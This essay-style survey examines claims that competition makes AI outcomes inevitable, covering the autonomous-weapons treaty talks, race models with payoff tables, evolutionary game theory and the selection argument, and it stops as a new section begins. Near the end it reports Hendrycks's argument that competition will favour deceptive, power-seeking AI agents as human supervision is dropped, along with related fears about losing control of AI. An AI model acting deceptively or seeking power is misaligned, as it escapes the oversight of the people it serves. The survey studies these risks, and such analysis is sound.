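# Claims that competition makes an outcome inevitable in AI strategy

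## What it means to call an outcome inevitable

An inevitability claim is a claim that an outcome will occur whatever the people involved choose to do. Such claims are common in AI strategy, the field that studies how companies and governments should act as artificial intelligence becomes more capable. Writers in the field have argued that states will build autonomous weapons, that developers will cut safety work and that machines will replace human workers. They usually cite competition as the reason. A company or government that holds back while its rivals press ahead expects to lose profit, power or even its survival, and this expected loss is called "competitive pressure".

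In July 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute hosts and more than 34,000 people have signed. It concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet set criteria. The signatories wrote that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead, and they expected the race to end in mass production. Because the weapons need no expensive or scarce raw materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and sooner or later reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The signatories therefore asked for a ban.

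Ten years later the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, used the same word to argue against holding back. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that the course of civilisation "has already been fixed", and that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

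The 2015 letter claims that a race is conditionally inevitable, meaning that it will occur unless some stated thing prevents it. The key sentence begins with "if", but it is equivalent to saying that a race will come unless every major military power holds back. The stated means of prevention was a ban, which the signatories thought achievable because chemists and biologists had supported agreements that prohibited chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had backed treaties against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

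Barnett and colleagues made an unconditional claim. They accepted that bans can delay a technology that offers a large and quick advantage, but said that no choice anyone can now make will prevent it from arriving.

Conditional and unconditional claims of inevitability are easy to confuse in practice. A writer may believe that only a treaty between the great powers could stop some development, think such a treaty hopeless, and so leave it out. The claim then looks unconditional, though it depends on an unstated and undefended forecast about diplomacy. One way to check is to ask what could prevent the outcome. If the writer can name something, the claim was conditional, and the argument should move to how likely that thing is.

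The phrase "whatever the people involved choose" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no single actor could prevent the outcome, or that all the actors together could not. A traffic jam is inevitable only in the first sense, because no driver can prevent it by staying at home, but there would be no jam if half of them did. Arguments from competition usually show inevitability only in the first sense, while unconditional inevitability requires the second.

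### The autonomous weapons talks in late 2026

Eleven years later, the ban the signatories asked for does not exist. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Delegates instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, the legal news service JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

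Most governments wanted more than this. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) cited the votes of 163 countries for a UN resolution in October as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

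*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed on the last night of the conference. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead, and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

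Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflict zones, but widespread rollout has not happened, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is still no ban, and the weapons have not become as common as Kalashnikovs. It is hard to judge the 2015 prediction by this record, because the signatories did not say when the arms race would happen.

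The talks do show how demanding the condition is. By the signatories' reasoning, one major power pushing ahead is enough to start a race, so 98 willing states do not meet the condition if the United States or Russia stays out. Some observers now favour a process outside the CCW, where no single state would hold a veto. That could produce a treaty sooner, but it would not by itself bring in the states that used the veto.

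### Whether, when, in what form and through whom

People who call an outcome inevitable often fail to say when it will happen. They also often treat four separate questions as one: whether it will happen at all, by when, in what form, and who will bring it about. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other three.

How likely a prediction is to come true depends heavily on how broadly it describes the outcome. "Some army will one day field a weapon that picks its own targets" is a very safe prediction, and if activists are right, it has already come true. "Every significant military power will mass-produce such weapons" is a far bolder one, and a person could accept the first and doubt the second. In general, a claim is easier to defend when the outcome is vague and the period allowed for it is long, but it is also less useful to anyone who has to make a decision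 this year.

Someone may accept that an outcome is coming and still have strong reasons to want it later. Even firm believers in inevitability concede that timing can change, as Barnett and colleagues did when they allowed that bans can delay a technology. They treated this as a minor concession, but delay can matter a lot to the people who live through it. If a worker is 55 in 2030 and her occupation disappears that year, she loses her living, but if it disappears in 2045, she has probably already retired. A decade's delay can also leave time to write laws, build defences or test a system properly.

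The 2015 letter itself illustrates the question of form. Its definition of autonomous weapons excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The same aircraft can fall on either side of that line, depending on whether a person has to choose the target. One could therefore think armed drones are unavoidable and still think it an open question whether they will choose their own targets. The signatories proposed a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", so their demand concerned the form the weapons would take.

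The claim that "someone will build it" is compatible with almost any builder, yet much of the debate in AI strategy is over whether a careful developer or a careless one gets there first, or a democracy or a dictatorship. A writer who says "if we don't, they will" concedes that who builds it is not fixed. That argument is a reason to act only if it matters who builds it.

### Inevitability, probability and fatalism

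An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. An office worker will almost certainly eat lunch tomorrow, but she could skip it if she had a reason to.

An outcome is unconditionally inevitable if it follows from every course of action open to the people involved, including joint action. It is conditionally inevitable if it follows from every course except those that include a stated preventive measure, such as an enforced treaty. It is highly probable if people are likely to take some course that leads to it. A forecaster can put 95% on an arms race because she expects governments to choose badly, while believing that they could choose well. Her forecast is no reason to stop trying to persuade them, since the remaining 5% includes cases in which persuasion worked. "Virtually inevitable" could mean either that almost no course of action avoids the outcome or that people will almost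 surely not take the ones that do.

A fatalist, by contrast, believes that the outcome will come no matter what anyone does, and that deliberation is therefore pointless. Cicero recorded the ancient version of this argument, in which a sick man need not call a doctor because, if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor.

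Arguments from competition resemble the Stoic's reply more than the fatalist's argument. In these arguments, generals, investors and engineers bring about the outcome through their decisions, which are predictable because they respond to incentives. If the incentives changed, the decisions might change too. To conclude that the future is fixed, a writer must add that nobody can change the incentives enough to alter the outcome. This brings the claim close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it.

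### The standard argument

Most claims of this kind in AI strategy draw on a single six-step argument, though few writers state every step.

1. The technology gives an advantage to whoever has it.
2. Rivals will pursue it.
3. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.
4. Unilateral restraint, meaning that one actor holds back without any assurance that others will, changes only who gets there first.
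5. So the outcome will occur.
6. So we should pursue it.

Steps 1 to 5 are factual claims, and evidence about technology, rivals and treaties bears on each of them. Step 6 is a claim about what should be done. None of the earlier steps makes a claim of that kind, so step 6 cannot follow from them without a further premise about what is worth doing. Barnett and colleagues supplied one, arguing separately that full automation would be a good thing.

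The 2015 letter accepted something like the first two steps, saying that the weapons would be attractive to armies and that one power's programme would set off others. But it rejected step 3, citing the weapons treaties that scientists had supported, and so never reached step 5. The same worry about rivals can therefore support a campaign for a ban in one text and a case for speeding up in another.

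The argument therefore depends heavily on step 3. Without it, the argument shows at most that the outcome will occur unless the rivals reach an enforceable agreement. Step 4 is also somewhat doubtful, mainly because of the word "only". If a trailing developer stops work, perhaps nothing changes except the list of competitors. But if the leader stops and its rivals had been copying its results, the outcome may be delayed by years or take a different form.

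### The vocabulary of rivalry

Steps 2 to 4 rely on ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Five terms are enough to follow the arguments, and none requires mathematics.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an example. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a fatal crash. An equilibrium is not necessarily good or the only one possible. Driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and Sweden switched from left to right in 1967 by having everyone change on the same day.

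In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by defecting (refusing to hold back) whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Suppose two grocers in a small town would both like to close on Sundays, but each would rather have the whole town's Sunday trade than the day off. If one closes, the other does better by opening and taking that trade. If one opens, the other does better by opening too, to avoid losing customers. So both open, and both end up worse off than if both had closed.

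In a second town, the only difference is that each grocer values a free Sunday more than the extra takings, provided that the rival also closes. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each actor prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. Both shops may still open every Sunday, in which case a passer-by could not tell the two towns apart. But the grocers in the second town would close if each were confident that the other would, whereas those in the first would be tempted to open even then.

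People who borrow these terms do not always say which case they mean. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to adversaries. The Reuters report in the newspaper Dawn added that only 35 of the 85 countries at that month's summit on military AI in Spain had signed its 20 principles. The worry that adversaries will not match one's restraint arises in both games. Which game governments are in depends on what they would do if they were sure that their adversaries would hold back.

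Coordination is any arrangement that makes one actor's restraint depend on the restraint of others, such as a treaty, law, norm or industry agreement. The grocers might promise each other to close on Sundays, or ask the town council for a by-law with a fine. A promise may be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma they probably need the fine or some other penalty that makes opening on Sunday worse for each grocer than closing.

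Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It takes the grocers almost no effort, since either can walk past the other's shop on a Sunday and see whether the lights are on. It would be harder if one of them could sell quietly from a back door. Autonomous weapons seem closer to this second case. They require no rare material that inspectors could track, and the difference between a drone that waits for a human decision and one that does not may be only in the software.

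## The race argument: if we do not build it, a rival will

In AI strategy, the argument that competition makes an outcome inevitable usually describes a race. Proponents argue that someone will build far more capable AI, so a country or company that holds back only lets a worse rival build it first. The goal is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would far outdo people at nearly all of it.

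### From *Superintelligence* to "Winning the Race"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the race argument's vocabulary in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the book's pages on collaboration, Bostrom thought a "race dynamic" might set in if several projects were close to building advanced AI and the first to succeed would gain a great deal. Competition might then force all sides to give up safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom also coined "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", a definition Mateusz quotes in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis.

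Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that competition means the United States has to win. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later and bring a decisive military advantage. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes China as still a serious contender and warns that, if it came first, it might set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The essays also treat the control of superhuman systems as a hard problem that researchers can probably solve with a great deal of work.

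Later in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If Lovely is right, the commission's document relied on the claim that a rival would build AGI anyway without supporting it.

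By 2025 the race had become official US policy. President Trump rescinded a Biden order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). According to the plan, competition requires the government to remove barriers to innovation, and the country with the biggest AI sector will set the world's standards for the technology and grow richer and militarily stronger as a result. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later went further and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

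By then, the claimed stakes of winning were smaller. Aschenbrenner wanted haste because the winner might rule the world, whereas the Action Plan called for it for the sake of standards, growth and military strength, which countries normally pursue without suspending their other concerns. Hegseth's remark at least weighs one risk against another, as an argument for racing should. Whether racing is the best choice depends on the result of that comparison.

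### Two payoff tables

In this example, two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves, with payoffs in arbitrary units. If there is no disaster, each gets 50 when both make the same choice, but when only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. A disaster gives both of them 0, whoever caused it. A state's expected payoff is therefore its no-disaster payoff multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens.

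| | Payoff without disaster | Risk of disaster, Table A | Risk of disaster, Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 50 each | 5% | 5% |
| One races alone | 100 to the racer, 10 to its rival | 20% | 60% |
| Both race | 50 each | 40% | 70% |

The lower set of risks produces Table A, in which each cell gives State 1's expected payoff and then State 2's.

| Table A | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
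|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 80 |
| State 1 races | 80, 8 | 30, 30 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 80 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 30 by racing and 8 by holding back. So both race and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 47.5 they would each get if neither raced.

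| Table B | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 47.5, 47.5 | 4, 40 |
| State 1 races | 40, 4 | 15, 15 |

In Table B, a state whose rival holds back gets 47.5 by holding back too and 40 by racing, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state whose rival races gets 15 by racing and 4 by holding back. This makes it an assurance game, in which each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

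The two tables differ only in the estimated risk of disaster from racing. The states' goals and their hostility to each other are the same in both. With these payoffs, a state is no longer tempted to race alone once doing so carries a risk above 52.5%. That threshold is very high because a disaster is scored at 0, just 10 points below losing the race safely. If a disaster scored −400, the threshold would be 14.5%. So two governments with the same intelligence about each other could disagree about which game they are in because one of them thinks extinction is much worse than defeat.

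*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone's payoff is 0. A state that builds alone either wins or brings about doom, so building stops being tempting when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The formula does not include how bad it is to lose to the rival, so fear of a Chinese or American victory cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it makes a state want more certainty about its rival before it holds back. The threshold would be higher if leaders valued winning enormously, which a commenter on the post said they might, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

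Three researchers at RAND, a US think tank, derived a similar condition. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to some lower value x. Acceleration by either imposes a cost c on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

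(0.5 − x) × (first mover's payoff − second mover's payoff) > c,

and a coordination game with the structure of Table B if the inequality runs the other way. Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins a quarter of the time. The left side is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, so a shared cost of 15 leaves the countries trapped and a cost of 25 does not.

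In this model, one of the countries always builds AGI, even if both keep to the baseline pace. Restraint here means building it more carefully, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could decide not to build it. When Abraham and colleagues repeated the game over many rounds, restraint became easier to sustain if AGI was unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brought large benefits in the meantime. A belief that AGI is very near therefore strengthens the case for racing, even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

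### "Racing to the Precipice"

The tables offer only two choices, but a developer can also cut its safety work by degrees. The best-known model of that decision comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which predates Bostrom's book by a year. It has five ingredients:

- There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
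- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions cost speed.
- Teams share a level of enmity e. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins without one. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

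The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also runs slightly more risk in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium as long as it is below 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

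Armstrong and colleagues plotted their results as graphs. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Capability also has a large effect on risk. For two teams at full enmity, doubling μ to 2 cuts the three risks to 0%, 33% and 42%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

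The model supports Bostrom's warning that competition can destroy safety, since a disaster is more likely than not in several of these cases. It gives less support to the idea that competition must destroy safety, because two competing teams with moderate enmity and no knowledge of each other's strength still take full precautions. Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes would put the players in the most dangerous rows, since a government that regards a rival's victory as the end of freedom has an enmity close to 1. The model also assumes that every team builds, so it cannot show that building is unavoidable. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that friendlier teams make safer AI, and suggested shared technology, joint projects and agreements as ways to leave the equilibrium.

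### When unsafe racing spreads

The teams in Armstrong's model calculate their best response and move straight to equilibrium, but real developers may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory models this imitation by letting strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race that lasts many rounds. Some developers always follow safety procedures, others never do, and a third kind starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

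When the finish is close, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times sooner and each loses its winnings with probability p. Developers therefore do better on average if all are safe whenever (1 − p)s < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), a higher threshold, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

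Suppose cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also benefits the group most. If the risk is above 78%, safe development spreads without outside help. Between these levels, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, and Han and colleagues thought regulation was necessary in this range. The range widens with more teams because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer who cuts corners and wins. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), also found a large region of this kind.

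At a 60% risk, unsafe developers dominate a short race, but safe developers and copiers take over a long one, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues found that regulators should encourage risk-taking in some long races. Later work by the same group, reviewed in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), found that punishing all unsafe development can suppress useful innovation. Punishing it only in developers who had voluntarily committed to safety avoided most of that loss.

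"Better off" here refers only to the developers. The model measures welfare as their average payoff, and in its main version the setback falls on the developer who took the risk. An extension spreads the damage among all the racers but still does not count people outside the race. A 30% chance that a company loses its investment may be worth accepting for speed, but that does not justify a 30% chance of a catastrophe for everyone, so the model's lower threshold should not be read as a safe level of risk for the public.

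People do not follow the model closely either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. A player's general taste for risk also did not predict unsafe choices.

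The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice, with players more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Still, the experiment casts some doubt on the hope that better estimates of the danger will be enough to move rivals out of a race, because players responded to a rival's restraint but showed no detectable response when the risk was raised by half.

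### Does AI have an arms race's payoffs?

Critics of the race argument mostly accept that companies and governments are racing. But they deny that this shows racing is in anyone's interest, since people can misjudge their strategic situation.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race, in which one side can get ahead and win, because with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace listed several factors that change the strategic situation, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better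 to sprint first, and more carefully than Bob.

Grace also observed that the payoffs of the people in the race can differ from everyone else's. It may matter little to the public whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a lot to the two companies' researchers and investors. A company could therefore face the payoffs in Table A while the public it puts at risk faces those in Table B. Grace did not try to show which table is right, so her argument mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who say that the incentives force a race, who then have to estimate those incentives.

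In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assessed the race argument on its supporters' own premises. They granted that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They concluded that a race would create three dangers. First, a rival that sees such a project nearing completion has a reason to attack before it is finished. Second, a system able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such a lead would leave little time to develop controls. Third, even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose of a race to save democracy.

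The danger of attack is the hardest to avoid. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or thought they might win. Rivals who do not understand the stakes are not racing, so there is no race. Hiding the project would be very difficult, given the data centres and supply chains involved. Rivals who think they can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety work.

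The two conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their example, both states get 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. They suggest that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to produce this game, but in Table A a lone racer faces a 20% risk of disaster and still does better by racing. Their argument holds only if the dangers are large or a disaster is far worse than defeat, and a state that cares above all about its survival may see little difference between disaster and defeat.

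Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. If it considers the two outcomes equally terrible, it will build. However, the example treats the 20% as fixed. A treaty that cut it to 5% would reverse the choice, and Katzke and Futerman argue that such a treaty could be worthwhile even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, and they also think it far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

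The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won the electricity race in any sense that mattered to the balance of power. Edison got rich, but every developed country now has electricity, and the same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without stealth bombers still had slightly worse bombers. Alexander thought AI was more like the bomber unless it could improve itself so quickly that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight. In that case nobody would have time to correct the system's faults, and losing control would be a much bigger worry than losing to China. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss the danger because AI is an ordinary technology and also refuse to slow down because the race is all-important.

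A smaller prize can remove any dilemma, even if the risks stay low. If the risks are those in Table A, but a lone racer gets 55 without a disaster and its rival gets 45, racing against a restrained rival yields 44, less than the 47.5 from mutual restraint. Holding back against a racer yields 36, more than the 30 from joining in. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the other state does.

Arbel and Tokson applied the same objection to US policy in the legal publication Lawfare. They argued that the race with China has no finish line because each side will keep acquiring new capabilities, and only conquering or permanently disabling the other would end it. They also argued that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its o1 model in September 2024, but the release showed that AI could be improved by letting it reason for longer before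 answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs, and Anthropic has described Chinese campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Leaks on this scale strengthen the doubt about step 4 of the standard argument, because a leader that slows down also slows the rivals who copy it. But copying only explains how a follower stays close, and does not show that the follower would stop if the leader did. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. Frontier AI depends on chips that are hard to copy as well as on ideas that spread easily.

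### The reply from a lasting lead

Supporters of racing can answer most of these objections. If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a permanent lead over its rivals, then electricity is the wrong comparison, and four months may be enough. The prize for racing alone would be much larger than in Table B, and if it were large enough, the reasoning in Table A would apply again.

The arithmetic supports them. At Table B's 60% risk, racing alone beats mutual restraint if the prize without disaster is above 118.75. If that prize rises from 100 to 150, a lone racer expects 60, compared with 47.5 under mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The RAND condition also favours racing more as the gap between first and second place grows.

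*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race to build superintelligence and when they would pause. It was written to defend a moratorium on superintelligence, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the winner's advantage is 70% as large, a mutual pause becomes stable at about 0.8 times.

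Getting both sides to pause is harder when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave alike. It will pause whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, because it has little to gain from hurrying. The laggard will keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because a leader that pauses gives it a chance to catch up. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard does not, which is what American opponents of a pause fear. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because concern about losing control is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. But the American government moved the other way in 2025, so growing public concern has not reliably changed what states do.

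It is unclear whether anyone could obtain a lasting lead. The main route is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable lead if the gains were exponential, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. Mateusz adds that even great superiority may not let a state impose its will, and points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A state that raced for a decisive advantage but gained only a large one could end up in an armed stand-off that leaves both sides worse off.

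The reply also assumes that a bigger prize leaves the risk unchanged, which Katzke and Futerman give a reason to doubt. Slow progress would let rivals keep up or intervene, so a lead that nobody can close probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Developers would then have the least time to test what they had built. If the jump that raises the prize to 150 also raises the risk of racing alone from 60% to 70%, the lone racer's expected payoff is 45. That is less than the 47.5 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium again.

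## The selection argument: only the most competitive survive

In the race argument, actors compete because they fear what will happen if they hold back. The selection argument relies instead on selection, the process by which some kinds of actor become more common because they survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. Suppose some companies cut their safety work, others refuse, and the ones that cut it grow faster. After enough years, most of the industry will consist of companies that cut safety, even if no company ever changed its approach in response to competition.

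Building trust is less effective against selection than in an assurance game, where two rivals who trust each other can both hold back. If a newcomer without their scruples can enter the market and outgrow them, it can replace them both even if they trust each other.

### From firms to machines

The economist Armen Alchian set out the classic version in 1950. Economists had long assumed that firms maximise their profits, and critics objected that managers know too little about the future to do so. Alchian replied that economists could do without the assumption. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving would be on that road, although no driver had known about the petrol. In the same way, firms that happen to be profitable stay in business, and other firms copy them. But a firm needs only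 a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, so a firm with weak competitors can be fairly wasteful or kind and still stay in business.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to states in 1979. According to John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Waltz disliked the assumption that states are rational and relied instead on "the process of selection". In this process, states that conform to successful practices "more often rise to the top", and the rest "fall by the wayside". On Mearsheimer's reading, Waltz assumed that states often act unstrategically and that the international system punishes them for it.

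In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) extended the argument to the whole future of intelligent life. Evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. In one scenario, people learn to hand all their thinking to external programs that are not conscious. If the people who hand over the most are also the most productive, the result could be a thriving economy with no conscious beings left in it. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits lead to success.

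Kaj Sotala, who retold this scenario in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), compared unconstrained AI systems to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept a virus's genetic material copying itself in test tubes. The strands that took over had lost most of their genes, which they no longer needed and which slowed their copying. Sotala feared that respect for human life and property might be a similar burden to an AI system.

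The best-known popular account, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get more of what they are competing for by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice eventually replace those who refuse. For example, rats on an island with plenty of food might have time for art. Once there are as many rats as the island can feed, a group that gives up art to forage will outbreed the rest, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination had kept such traps from destroying everything people value, but expected technology to weaken all of these except coordination. The essay ends with the hope of a "Gardener", a power that promotes human values and is strong enough to keep competition in check.

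*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumed completely selfish behaviour, and that kindness can win if people are only 95% selfish. This answers a claim about motives well, but the selection argument does not depend on everyone being selfish. If the kind rats have fewer surviving young, they still die out. The 5% of unselfishness helps only if it changes who prospers, for instance by leading enough people to refuse to deal with cheats.

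Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to AI systems. He argued that companies and armed forces will adopt the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals, and will gradually stop supervising them because supervision is slow and expensive. He expected the agents that spread most to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Some developers might build altruistic agents, but less altruistic agents from other developers would outcompete them.

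### Four conditions and an equation

Hendrycks took three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Predicting what selection will do by some date also requires a fourth condition, about time.
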